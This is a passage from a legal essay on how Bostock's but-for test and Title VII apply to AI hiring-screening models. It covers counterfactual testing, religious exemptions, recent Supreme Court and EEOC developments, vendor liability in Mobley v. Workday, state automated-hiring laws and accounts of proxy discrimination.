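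Krishnamurthi shares Eyer's aims but thinks the test covers too little and too much. He argues that it misses rules against bisexual people and some disguised rules against transgender people. To show that it covers too much, he imagines a white employee who calls a Black coworker a racial slur and loses his job under an anti-bigotry policy. A Black employee who used the same word might have kept his job, so the white employee's race is a but-for cause of the firing. Krishnamurthi thinks the firing should be legal, and he warns that the same reasoning threatens affirmative action. Eyer considers the added risk slight, because much of what critics fear from the test has already happened under existing law.

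Berman and Krishnamurthi add that a fact can be a but-for cause without being anyone's reason. A diner who stops at a Libertarian Party meeting on her way to a restaurant arrives just after it has given away its last table. She would have got the table if she weren't a Libertarian, but the restaurant did not turn her away because of her politics. The majority requires intent, which excludes this case. It is harder to explain why the restaurant did nothing wrong under a theory that plays down intent.

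Berman and Krishnamurthi conclude that judges should weigh text, purpose, history and present moral commitments together, rather than look for the answer in the text alone. They believe this approach probably supports the result in *Bostock*. It can protect bisexual employees without contrived logic, but employers would find it harder to predict what a court will decide.

### Can sex be changed on its own?

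All these arguments assume that we can at least imagine changing a person's sex and then ask what else to hold fixed. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) question that assumption. They criticize causal diagrams, in which researchers draw an arrow from one variable to another to show what affects what. These diagrams assume modularity, meaning that you can alter one causal link without disturbing the others.

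They use a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 percent of the men who applied and 35 percent of the women. The gap vanished within departments; it arose because women tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws one arrow from sex to admission and another that runs through the choice of department, and he identifies the first with intentional discrimination. To measure it, we imagine that everyone applies to the same department and then change only the sex on the form.

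Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this approach treats sex as a bodily trait, like shoe size, that causes social facts such as which subjects women study. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman in our society, so stripping them all away also removes what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. They would rather diagram what makes up a social category and then argue about which parts an employer may act on.

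The problem is easier to see in *Bostock*. For a man, being gay means being attracted only to men, so his sex and attraction do not cause him to be gay, which is why no experiment could show which comparator is right. But judges still have to decide cases, and the criticism does not tell them which comparator to use. The examples of the mechanic and the interracial couple give them a reason to choose the majority's.

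### What this means for testing a model

A common-sense way to test a screening model is to switch an applicant's sex in the data and see whether the score changes. The result can depend on how the employer arranged its data.

Suppose a model receives each applicant's sex and the sex of their spouse, and deducts five points if the two are the same. A man with a husband gives answers worth 72 points, but the deduction lowers his score to 67, below the cutoff of 70. If a tester changes only the field for his sex, the score rises to 72 and the test detects discrimination.

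Suppose the employer instead records sex and orientation, and the model deducts five points from anyone marked "gay." If every gay applicant is married to someone of the same sex and every straight applicant to someone of the opposite sex, this model gives the same scores as the first one. But when the tester changes only the field for sex, the man's record becomes that of a lesbian and the score stays at 67, so the model passes the test.

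*Bostock* supports the first result. To apply the majority's comparison to the second model, the tester has to change the man's sex and also change "gay" to "straight", so that the imagined applicant is still attracted to men. Berman and Krishnamurthi's principle would hold orientation fixed instead, but it depends on the decision-maker's reasons, and a model has none. A tester using that principle would have to examine the reasons of the people who built or bought the model.

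If a model deducts points from bisexual applicants, changing the sex field will not reveal the penalty. The tester has to change only the orientation field. That will show that the model penalizes bisexual applicants, but the majority's but-for test does not establish that the penalty violates Title VII.

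## Which employers and decisions does the ruling reach, and who can enforce it?

*Bostock* interpreted Title VII, so it binds only the employers that Title VII covers. Section 701(b) covers employers with at least 15 employees on every working day in 20 or more weeks of the current or preceding calendar year. A café with ten employees can reject an applicant for being gay without violating Title VII, although state law may forbid it. The definition excludes Indian tribes and tax-exempt private clubs but includes state and local governments such as Clayton County. A separate section protects applicants for most federal jobs.

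Title VII covers more than hiring and firing. Section 703(a)(2) also forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify" applicants in a way that tends to deprive them of job opportunities because of sex. This provision matters for screening models because they often rank applicants and leave the final choice to a recruiter. If a model moved every gay applicant to the bottom of the list, an applicant could argue that the ranking itself was an unlawful classification, regardless of what the recruiter did next.

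### Religious employers

Section 702 lets religious organizations prefer "individuals of a particular religion," so a Catholic school may choose to hire only Catholics. Judges disagree about whether the school may also reject a Catholic who is married to someone of the same sex. On the narrow reading, section 702 exempts the school only from religious discrimination claims, so this applicant can sue for sex discrimination. On the broad reading, the school may require employees to live by its teachings, because Title VII defines religion to include practice as well as belief. The Supreme Court has not decided which reading is correct.

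Courts have often avoided the question by using the ministerial exception, a First Amendment rule that bars discrimination claims by employees who perform important religious duties, even if the employer had no religious reason for its decision. In *Our Lady of Guadalupe School v. Morrissey-Berru*, decided three weeks after *Bostock*, the Supreme Court applied the exception to two Catholic school teachers who were not clergy, looking at what they did rather than at their titles.

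Lower courts have since applied the exception to jobs that sound secular. In *McMahon v. World Vision* (2025), a Christian charity offered Aubry McMahon a job as a customer service representative and withdrew the offer when it learned she was married to a woman. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the charity because its representatives pray with donors and explain its mission to them. A charity that uses a screening model to fill such jobs could raise the same defense.

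Businesses that are not religious organizations have sought exemptions from Title VII under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act. *Bostock* left the question of how the Act affects Title VII for later cases. Braidwood Management is a for-profit Texas company with about 70 employees, whose Christian owner objects to employing people in same-sex relationships. In *Braidwood Management v. EEOC* (2023), the Fifth Circuit held that the Act protects the company from Title VII on this point. The court accepted that the government may have a compelling interest in preventing discrimination generally, but found that the EEOC had not shown a compelling interest in denying Braidwood an exemption. It also reversed a ruling that had let Braidwood sue on behalf of other religious businesses.

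The Act restricts the government, and several appeals courts have held that it gives an employer no defense when a private person sues. An applicant might therefore be able to bring a claim that the EEOC could not. According to Law360's *EEOC Gender Identity Bias Pact Draws House Dems' Scrutiny*, the EEOC also agreed in a settlement not to pursue certain gender identity claims against a Christian business group, and two Democratic lawmakers questioned whether the agency has the power to make such a promise.

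None of these defenses helps an ordinary company that buys a biased model and has no religious objection to the applicants it rejects.

### Two Supreme Court decisions since *Bostock*

The Supreme Court has twice ruled against transgender people who relied on *Bostock* outside employment. In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), it upheld a Tennessee law that bans puberty blockers and hormones for minors as a treatment for gender dysphoria, the distress that can come from a mismatch between a person's sex and gender identity. The challengers argued that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Chief Justice Roberts saw no need to decide whether *Bostock* applied "beyond the Title VII context," as KEYT, a California television station, reported.

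Roberts did, however, try the comparison with a transgender boy who wants testosterone for gender dysphoria, a treatment Tennessee law forbids. If the boy's sex were male instead of female, the law would still forbid it unless he had another condition that the law allows doctors to treat with testosterone. Roberts concluded that neither the boy's sex nor his transgender status is a but-for cause of the refusal. The dissenters replied that a boy identified as male at birth may take the same drug to develop like other boys. As in *Bostock*, the answer depends on what we hold fixed when we change someone's sex in the comparison. But the case concerned medical treatment, and the decision did not reconsider what Title VII requires of employers.

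The U.S. Supreme Court issued the second decision, *West Virginia v. B. P. J.*, on June 30, 2026. West Virginia and Idaho bar transgender girls and women from female school and college sports teams. B. P. J., a transgender girl who wanted to run on her school's girls' teams, argued that West Virginia's law violates the Constitution and Title IX, which bans sex discrimination in federally funded education. Justice Kavanaugh, who had dissented in *Bostock*, wrote the opinion upholding both states' laws.

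B. P. J. argued that Title IX should work as Title VII does in *Bostock*. Kavanaugh answered that Title VII generally requires employers to ignore a worker's sex, whereas Title IX regulations expressly allow separate teams. He called Title VII and *Bostock* "not relevant in this very different statutory and factual context." The three liberal Justices disagreed with much of the opinion, but Education Week (2026) reported that they also rejected the argument from *Bostock*.

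Gorsuch joined the majority and wrote separately to explain why he saw no conflict with his opinion in *Bostock*. Everyone in that case agreed that firing someone because of sex is discrimination, but they disputed whether firing someone for being transgender is "because of" sex. The dispute in *B. P. J.* was whether running a girls' team is discrimination at all. Gorsuch concluded that it is not, because Title IX authorizes such teams.

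An ordinary hiring claim does not raise this difficulty, since Title VII expressly bars employers from refusing to hire someone because of sex. The law firm Stinson, in *Employment Implications of the Supreme Court's Decision Impacting Transgender Athletes*, concludes that the majority accepted *Bostock*'s holding and only declined to extend it. So neither *Skrmetti* nor *B. P. J.* changes the rule for an employer that rejects applicants for being gay or transgender.

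*B. P. J.* may still affect harder employment cases. *Bostock* only assumed that "sex" has a biological meaning, but Gorsuch now describes that meaning as how the Court "read the word," and the majority reads Title IX the same way. No other justice joined his opinion, so it does not bind lower courts, but it makes it harder to protect nonbinary applicants by arguing that "sex" includes gender identity. Dorf on Law's *The BPJ Majority Adopts the Bostock Dissenters' Methodology* (2026) goes further, arguing that the new majority reads statutes the way *Bostock*'s dissenters did.

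Employers cannot rely on the Court's constitutional reasoning, either. The Court allowed the states to exclude all transgender girls based on general differences between the sexes, without comparing individual athletes. But Title VII protects each individual, so accurate statistics about a group are no defense, as in *Manhart*.

### The EEOC's retreat

The EEOC has narrowed what it does for transgender workers. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to enforce sex discrimination laws on the basis that there are two sexes, male and female. He made Andrea Lucas acting chair of the EEOC the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FreeState Justice v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*. The agency then paused its work on charges (formal complaints workers file with it) involving gender identity.

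The EEOC has since resumed investigating some gender identity charges. Mealey's, in *Federal Judge* (2026), describes a policy that limits these investigations to hiring, firing and promotion. The law firm Parsons Behle, in *Court Dismisses Lawsuit Brought by LGBTQ Advocacy Group Against EEOC*, adds that the agency has not resumed processing charges of harassment or retaliation. The EEOC can therefore investigate a charge from a transgender applicant who thinks a screening model rejected her because of her gender identity, but not one from an employee whose coworkers threaten and insult him for being transgender.

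But accepting a charge is only the first step, and the agency has shown little interest in pursuing these cases. It withdrew from lawsuits it had already filed for transgender workers. In one, three employees alleged pervasive sexual harassment, including a supervisor's demand to know about one employee's genitals. They hired their own lawyers and continued the case, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In June 2026, The Advocate's *'It's coming from the top'* (2026) described an email in which a federal investigator told Flint Del Sol, a transgender educator, that the agency could no longer move forward with his case and attributed the decision to "the chain of command."

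This may not change soon. Law360's *EEOC Top Cop Pick Evasive On LGBTQ+ Bias Enforcement* reports that in November 2026 Trump's nominee for general counsel, who would run the agency's lawsuits, sidestepped a senator's questions about gender identity. The EEOC has also stopped pursuing disparate impact charges, which makes it even less useful to people rejected by a neutral model.

FreeState Justice, a legal services group in Maryland, challenged the gender identity policy in court. It argued in its complaint, published by Democracy Forward (2025), that the EEOC was refusing to process valid charges "simply because of who the charging party is." Chief Judge George Russell dismissed the case on June 12, 2026. He held that FreeState lacked standing, meaning it had not suffered the kind of injury required to sue, and that courts cannot review how the agency uses its discretion to investigate.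 He still called the agency's decision "deeply troubling," according to the Associated Press (2026). Because he dismissed the case without prejudice, FreeState may file it again. The National Women's Law Center, one of the groups representing FreeState, reports that FreeState filed a notice of appeal on August 10.

Marc Seawright, a transgender man who was the EEOC's director of information and governance strategy, has got further. He sued the agency in April 2026, claiming that its retreat on transgender rights itself created a hostile workplace for him and other LGBTQ+ staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-EEOC Worker Sues Civil Rights Agency Over Transgender Bias* (2026). On October 2 a federal magistrate judge let the suit go ahead, finding that the allegations plausibly showed a hostile work environment, as Golden (2026) reported in *Transgender former EEOC employee may proceed with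 bias lawsuit, judge says*.

Seawright could sue, although FreeState could not, because he says the EEOC mistreated him as its own employee. The judge has not decided whether his allegations are true. Because the case concerns how the EEOC treats its staff, a win for Seawright would not necessarily make the agency investigate anyone else's charge.

The EEOC can't overrule *Bostock* by changing its policies. *The Nation* notes that the agency can sue private employers but can't issue decisions that set legal precedent for them. It can issue such decisions for federal agencies, and in 2026 it decided that they may restrict transgender employees' use of bathrooms. JD Supra's *EEOC Says Agencies May Now Restrict Bathroom Access for Transgender Federal Workers* points out that this decision does not bind the courts.

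### How an applicant can sue

Rejected applicants can enforce Title VII themselves, but they must first file a charge with the EEOC within 180 days, or within 300 days where a state or local agency can also handle the complaint. If the EEOC dismisses the charge or takes no action for 180 days, the applicant can get a notice of the right to sue and then has 90 days to file a lawsuit. The EEOC cannot block the suit by declining to investigate, and a court decides for itself whether the employer broke the law.

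Workers continue to bring these cases. In April 2026 a federal court in Alabama refused to dismiss a suit by Rose Travis, who lost her job at a health care provider after coming out as transgender. The court found that she had adequately stated a claim under Title VII, according to Bloomberg Law's *Transgender Woman's Employment Bias Suit Survives Dismissal Bid* (2026). The law firm Franczek notes in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to EEOC's Shift Away from Investigating Gender Identity* that the FreeState decision left Title VII unchanged.

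Even before these changes, the EEOC could take only a small share of cases to court. Littler (2026), a law firm that represents employers, counted about 97 lawsuits that the agency brought over substantive issues in the year to September 30, 2026. But losing the agency's help matters more when software made the decision. Travis knew when she had come out and when she lost her job, but an applicant whom a model rejects may not know that the employer used a model, let alone which features lowered the score. The EEOC can subpoena an employer's records during an investigation, whereas an applicant who sues without the agency usually has to get past a motion to dismiss before a court will order the employer to hand them over.

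The possible award is also modest. Title VII caps combined damages for emotional harm and punishment at $50,000 if the employer has 100 or fewer employees, rising to $300,000 if it has more than 500. Lost wages are added to this. A lawyer may hesitate to take one applicant's case against a large company when analyzing the model could cost more than the applicant would win. Applicants can share that cost by suing together, and they may prefer to sue the company that makes the software if many employers use it.

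### Can applicants sue the software vendor?

Title VII defines an employer to include its agents. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants are relying on that definition to sue Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday, and all had turned him down.

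In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed Mobley's main claims to proceed. She rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not alleged that it recruited workers for employers or helped workers find jobs. But she held that Workday could be an agent of employers if, as he alleged, they had given it their traditional task of deciding which applicants to reject, even if software made those decisions. She distinguished this from a tool that mechanically applies an employer's criteria. She also dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, so the remaining federal claims rested on disparate impact.

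The plaintiffs have since added claims to the lawsuit, which Lin addressed in her latest major ruling, on June 22, 2026 (Reuters, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, in Claims Journal, 2026). She let the plaintiffs argue that Workday's software screens out disabled people by using proxies, such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure to add it. Workday denies all the claims and maintains that its tools assess only job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

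Lin also allowed claims under California's civil rights law by people who live outside the state and applied for jobs outside it. Workday had argued that the law did not cover them. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that Lin called this position "odd" at an earlier hearing because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every state and country where someone applied. She ruled that Workday could be liable under California law because it allegedly took part in the discrimination from its headquarters there.

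The applicants allege bias by race, sex, age and disability, not by sexual orientation or gender identity, so no ruling in the case applies *Bostock* to a screening model. But the argument about agents applies to any protected attribute. If other courts accept it, a gay applicant could sue both the employer and the vendor whose model rejects people for being gay. A vendor that only supplies software for sorting applications by the employer's own criteria would have a much better defense. Lin has so far ruled only on what the applicants may try to prove, and she has not found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

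### State laws

An applicant may be able to rely on state law instead of *Bostock*. More than 20 states name both sexual orientation and gender identity in their employment discrimination laws, and many of these laws cover businesses too small for Title VII. But in 2025 Iowa became the first state to remove gender identity from its civil rights law, although it kept sexual orientation.

California, Illinois, Colorado and New Jersey protect both sexual orientation and gender identity, and their definitions of sexual orientation cover bisexual people. These laws close the gap that *Bostock*'s but-for test leaves for bisexual applicants, because they don't require an applicant to show that sex made a difference.

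The four states have also written rules about automated hiring:

| State | Smallest employer its civil rights law covers | Rule on automated hiring | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 5 employees | Applies the existing ban on discrimination to automated systems; employers must keep related records for four years | October 2025 |
| Illinois | 1 employee | Bans AI that has a discriminatory effect and the use of ZIP codes as proxies; employers must give notice that they use AI | January 2026 |
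| New Jersey | 1 employee | Applies detailed disparate impact rules to automated hiring tools | December 2025 |
| Colorado | 1 employee | As passed in 2024, requires reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, with impact assessments and notices | Postponed in 2025 to June 30, 2026 |

California's rules treat a vendor that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent. Under the rules, courts can also consider whether anyone tested the system for bias, so an employer that never tested its model will have a harder time defending it. From January 1, 2027, separate privacy regulations will require many businesses to tell applicants about automated hiring decisions, and sometimes to let them opt out.

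An employer in Illinois can break the law by using a model that has a discriminatory effect, even if the employer never meant to exclude anyone. New Jersey's disparate impact rules are similar, but they let employers defend a practice that serves a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.

Colorado's 2024 law was the most ambitious of the four. Legislators postponed it to allow time for revisions, so its original text may not reflect what employers there must do now. The state's older civil rights law forbids employers from rejecting someone for being gay or transgender, whether a person or a program makes the decision.

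The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to drop it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and his order singled out Colorado's. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a particular law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

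Section 708 of Title VII preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. A state may therefore protect more people than *Bostock* does, or cover smaller employers. But it may not order an employer to raise gay applicants' test scores if section 703(l), the score-adjustment ban, makes that illegal.

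## May a screening model use sexual orientation or gender identity if it never sees an applicant's sex?

An employer might try to get around *Bostock* by keeping every applicant's sex out of the hiring process. The employers in the case described an application form that tells applicants to tick a box if they are homosexual or transgender. Someone then blacks out anything else that could reveal an applicant's sex, and the employer rejects everyone who ticked the box. The employer never learns whether it rejected men or women, so it seems odd to say that it rejected them because of sex.

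Justice Alito had raised a similar case at oral argument, in which a manager behind a "veil of ignorance" learns only that a candidate is the best one for the job and is attracted to people of the same sex (Take Care, *Sex Discrimination Behind the Veil Is Still Sex Discrimination*, 2019). According to The Advocate (2019), the employees' lawyer, Pamela Karlan, replied that there was no reported case like this and compared the candidate to Pat, a *Saturday Night Live* character whose sex nobody can work out. The example is much less far-fetched with screening models, which can reject thousands of applicants without anyone learning their sex.

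### The box on the application form

Writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, Justice Gorsuch answered that an employer using the form still discriminates because of sex. He compared it to a form with a single box for applicants who are "either black or Catholic." An employer that rejects everyone who ticks this box violates Title VII, even if it avoids learning any particular applicant's race or religion, because it has made hiring depend on race or religion.

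Gorsuch then asked readers to imagine an applicant who doesn't know what "homosexual" and "transgender" mean, and to try writing instructions for who should tick the box without using "man," "woman," "sex" or a synonym. He concluded that "it can't be done," so applicants have to consider their own sex to fill in the form.

Alito found neither reply convincing. Anyone who ticks the "black or Catholic" box is Black, Catholic or both, so the employer knows it is rejecting that person for a trait Title VII lists. A tick in the homosexual or transgender box doesn't reveal whether the applicant is male or female. He also objected that although applicants need to know their own sex to answer the question, the employer can reject them without knowing it. He noted that the US military once used a form that asked recruits whether they were homosexual, and refused to enlist those who were.

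Alito is right that the two boxes differ, but Take Care offers a closer comparison: an employer that rejects anyone in an interfaith marriage and knows nothing else about applicants' religion. The employer can't tell whether it has turned away a Catholic, a Jew or a Muslim, yet Take Care considers this plainly religious discrimination. Oyez's *Altitude Express v. Zarda* includes a similar answer about race from the law professor Andrew Koppelman. In *McLaughlin v. Florida* (1964), the Supreme Court struck down a law against unmarried interracial couples living together and rejected the argument that such laws treat both races equally. This is a good reply to an employer that says it treats men and women alike. It helps less with an employer that doesn't know which applicants are men and which are women, since the police in Florida presumably knew the race of the people they arrested.

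Gorsuch's exercise proves less than he suggests, because the words needed to explain a rule don't show by themselves why an employer adopted it. In *Kentucky Retirement Systems v. EEOC*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a disability pension plan violated the federal ban on age discrimination. The plan relied on age, so nobody could have described it without mentioning age, and it sometimes paid younger disabled retirees more than older ones. The Court still found no age discrimination, as Plaintiff Magazine's *U.S. Supreme Court further interprets ADEA* explains with some disapproval. The Court required proof that age had "actually motivated" the employer.

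The but-for test gives a better reason for Gorsuch's conclusion. The majority chose to compare a gay man with a woman who is also attracted to men. The man ticks the box and is rejected, but if he were a woman attracted to men, he would leave it blank and still be considered. His sex therefore affects his answer, and his answer determines whether he is rejected, even if the employer doesn't know his sex.

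The same reasoning applies to a screening model that takes the ticked box as an input but has no field for sex. If the model lowers the score of everyone who ticked the box, a gay man loses points that he would have kept as a woman attracted to men. A separate box for bisexual applicants would raise the problem that the but-for test already has with them, because their answer does not depend on their own sex.

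### Why accurate statistics are no defense

An employer might reply that it has nothing against gay applicants. It gave the trainer its personnel records, and the trainer found that employees who had ticked the box tended to leave sooner. If that is true, the employer is only using a sound prediction.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this kind of argument in *Manhart*. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had relied on mortality tables and its own experience in requiring its roughly 2,000 female employees to contribute 14.84 percent more to their pensions than men on the same salary.

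Many women die younger than the average man, and these women took home smaller paychecks without getting anything extra in retirement. The Court held that Title VII does not let an employer treat people only as members of a group. For example, if a job requires height, the employer may not reject a tall woman because most women are too short.

The department also argued that it based its charges on longevity, not sex. The Court answered that life expectancy depends on many things and that the department had considered only sex. Part of the gap in lifespans might have come from men smoking more. The department could not defend itself by proving that women's pensions cost more, because Title VII has no cost defense.

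This applies to screening models because they are built to predict individual performance. The Court wrote that employers may not use forbidden classifications to predict "individual risks, like individual performance." Even if gay employees left sooner on average, a model could not lawfully mark down a gay applicant for that reason, since he might stay for 20 years.

*Manhart* also bears on intent. The department chose to distinguish by sex, and actuarial data supplied the figure of 14.84 percent. An employer that knowingly includes sexual orientation in a model's training data, then hires by the resulting scores, has likewise chosen to let sexual orientation affect hiring, even if the software sets the size of the penalty. Intent would be less clear if the employer had handed over hundreds of columns of data without looking at them.

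The women in *Manhart* did not get their past payments back, because the Court thought pension administrators could reasonably have believed the practice was lawful. An employer that put sexual orientation into a hiring model today would find it harder to argue that it reasonably believed this was lawful.

### When the model guesses

Most job applications don't ask whether applicants are gay or transgender, but a model could estimate the probability that they are. Suppose a vendor's software reads an applicant's résumé and public posts and reports an 80 percent chance that he is gay, and the employer rejects everyone above 70 percent.

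The employer can't defend itself by saying that it didn't know an applicant's sex. In *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015), a clothing retailer rejected a Muslim applicant whose headscarf conflicted with its dress policy, and argued that it had no actual knowledge that she needed a religious exception. The Supreme Court held that Title VII "prohibits certain motives, regardless of the state of the actor's knowledge," according to Ogletree Deakins' *Supreme Court Rules Employer's Motive Not Knowledge Decides Disparate Treatment Claims*. An employer who acts on an "unsubstantiated suspicion" can break the law. Faegre Drinker (2015) quotes the Court's rule that an applicant's religious practice, "confirmed or otherwise," may not be a factor in the decision.

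A model's estimate that an applicant is 80 percent likely to be gay is a suspicion. *Abercrombie* concerned religion, but the Court was interpreting the same provision that bans sex discrimination. An employer that sets its software to find and reject gay applicants therefore acts with the motive that *Bostock* forbids.

The guess will sometimes be wrong. If the software labels a straight man gay, the employer rejects him because it believes he is a man attracted to men. It would have accepted a woman it believed was attracted to men. His sex is a but-for cause of the rejection even though the belief is false, so he should have a claim too.

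*Abercrombie* did not decide whether an employer can be liable if it has no suspicion at all. This question matters when a model estimates a trait internally without anyone at the company knowing.

### A stand-in chosen on purpose

An employer that wants to keep gay people out could do so without a checkbox for sexual orientation or an estimate of it, by using a feature that mostly gay people share. For example, it could tell its developer to make the model reject anyone whose résumé lists membership in a gay softball league. Gerald Bostock lost his job after joining such a league.

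Switching the applicant's sex in the data would not expose this rule. If we change "male" to "female" but leave the league on the résumé, the model still rejects the applicant. The evidence of discrimination is the employer's reason for choosing the feature.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993) comes closest to this situation, although it concerned age. The company fired Walter Biggins at 62, apparently a few weeks before he would have earned his pension. Pension rights depended on years of service, which usually increase with age, but the Court called age and years of service "analytically distinct." Firing someone to avoid paying a pension is therefore not necessarily age discrimination. The Court left open whether it would be age discrimination to use pension status as a proxy for age, by firing people close to a pension on the assumption that they are old.

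The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, later heard a case of this kind, *Tramp v. Associated Underwriters*. An insurer had allegedly told a company that it could cut its premiums by getting rid of older, sicker workers, and the company then fired the plaintiff. According to JD Supra, the trial court dismissed her claim, reasoning that health care costs are separate from age, but the appeals court sent it back for trial. The insurer's letters suggested that the company might have used costs as a stand-in for age, and there was no such evidence in *Hazen Paper*.

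On this reasoning, the employer with the softball rule intentionally discriminates, even if the rule also applies to a straight man who played in the league with his gay brother, because the employer took his membership as a sign that he was gay. A message telling the developer what the feature was for would be strong evidence of its purpose. Without one, the applicant would have to ask a jury to infer the purpose, perhaps from the lack of any other reason to consider softball.

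The Trump administration has accepted the general principle that a proxy can be illegal. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) quotes a July 2025 memorandum in which the Attorney General warned recipients of federal funds that it is illegal to design or apply neutral criteria in order to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic.

### A proxy nobody intended

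Suppose instead that no one gives the model a rule about softball. The trainer processes thousands of résumés and performance reviews and detects that employees who mention a gay sports league received lower ratings, perhaps because their managers disliked gay people. The screener then lowers the score of a new applicant who mentions such a league.

Whether his sex is a but-for cause of the low score may depend on what else we change with it. If we change only his sex and keep the rest of the résumé, he gets the same score. But if he had been a woman attracted to men all along, he would be straight and would probably never have joined a gay softball league. The same argument would make it sex discrimination to penalize almost anything that men and women do differently, including playing softball at all. *Bostock* avoids this result by requiring that the employer intentionally treat people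 differently because of sex.

That intent is hard to find here. The managers may have wanted to hurt the employees they reviewed, but they made no decision about this applicant. The developer wanted accurate predictions, and the employer wanted good staff. Swisher's 2026 *Stanford Law Review* essay, *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, calls the Supreme Court's intent tests "essentially useless" for algorithms because a statistical process has no intentions. It cites *Mobley v. Workday* as an example, where the court dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.

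Learning about the problem later may not be enough to establish intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a lifetime preference for veterans in state jobs when about 98 percent of veterans were men. Legislators could foresee that the preference would exclude women, but the Court required proof that they had adopted it "because of" that effect and not merely "in spite of" it. Although *Feeney* was decided under the Constitution rather than Title VII, an employer that discovers the softball penalty and keeps the model because it is cheap would use the same defense, and would lose if it had kept the model because it liked the penalty.

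The Court has also refused to treat a feature as sex merely because only one sex has it. In *General Electric Co. v. Gilbert*, which *Manhart* discusses, a company's disability plan excluded pregnancy. The exclusion affected only women, but the group that kept full coverage included both sexes, and the Court found no sex discrimination. Congress later amended Title VII to cover pregnancy. It has not done the same for membership in a gay sports league, and most gay applicants, like most straight ones, don't belong to one.

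Pronouns on a résumé are more complicated, because what they reveal depends on what surrounds them:

- A model might lower the score of everyone who states their pronouns. Changing an applicant's sex would make no difference, so this looks like a neutral rule.
- It might lower the score for "she/her" only when the first name is one that parents usually give to boys. A transgender woman named Michael would lose points that a woman identified as female at birth would normally keep. This matches the comparison in *Bostock*, even though the model has no field for sex or gender identity.
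- It might penalize "they/them," which many nonbinary people use. The majority's but-for test has trouble protecting them even when the employer acts openly.

An applicant hurt by the second rule has the strongest argument that sex is a but-for cause, but would still have to show that someone intended it. Applicants who can't show intent may have to rely on disparate impact.

### What makes a feature a proxy?

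Legal rules about proxies are hard to write partly because people mean different things by the word. Hellman, a law professor, sorts the accounts into three groups. On the intentional account, which she finds in *Feeney*, a feature is a proxy only if someone chose it because of its connection to a protected attribute. Statistical accounts define a proxy by what makes the feature useful. Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, for instance, call a feature a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the attribute. On the historical account, which Gabbrielle Johnson defends, a feature is a proxy if past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does.

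Each of these accounts handles some examples badly. Suppose a life insurer's model uses membership in a Facebook group for people with a genetic disease. That seems an obvious proxy for genetic information, but the historical account misses it because the members might want to meet even if nobody had discriminated against them. Prince and Schwarcz's account has trouble with ZIP codes. A lender's model may use them to exclude Black borrowers, but they also reflect wealth and income, so they would still predict repayment among borrowers of the same race.

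Hellman thinks we can't say which account of proxies is correct, and that the useful question is when the law should treat a feature as if it were the protected attribute. The answer depends on what discrimination means. If it means acting for a certain reason, models will almost never use proxies unless a person tells them to, but if it means that the attribute helped to cause the decision, they may use many. Hellman takes the second view and adds that using the feature must express something similar to using the attribute. On her view, a model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, uses a proxy for sex, because rejecting them expresses much the same thing as rejecting women.

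Here is how the accounts apply to the softball league when the model learned the penalty by accident:

| Account | A feature is a proxy if | The softball league |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | someone chose it for its link to the attribute | No |
| Prince and Schwarcz | it predicts the outcome only because of that link | Yes if biased reviews explain the low ratings; no if members often miss work for tournaments |
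| Johnson | past discrimination explains whom it picks out | Probably, if gay players formed the league because other teams rejected them |
| Hellman | the attribute helps cause the decision and the feature has a similar meaning | Probably, since people know what a gay league is |

Hellman's view best matches the common intuition about this case. But her test for meaning would be hard to apply to a model that combines hundreds of obscure features, none of which means anything to anyone. Courts are also unlikely to adopt her view under *Bostock*, because the majority combined a causal test with an intent requirement. Current law on disparate treatment remains closest to the intentional account.

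In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) leaves the legal question aside and breaks proxy discrimination into parts that an auditor can measure. Capacity is how accurately a feature can recreate the protected attribute, and use is whether the feature affects the model's output. He also asks whether using the feature leads to different results between groups, and whether the model uses the feature because of its capacity.

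To check use, an auditor could change "gay softball league" to "softball league" on a résumé and score it again. Capacity is harder to check. Membership is strong evidence that an applicant is gay, but few people are members and not being one is evidence of almost nothing, so the overall correlation with being gay may be weak. Tschantz also warns of the opposite problem, that there are so many ways to measure capacity that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and label almost any feature a proxy.

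Swisher would stop looking at individual features and test the model's output instead. He wants lawmakers to presume discrimination when a model's results carry too much information about a protected attribute. He measures this with mutual information, a quantity from information theory:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

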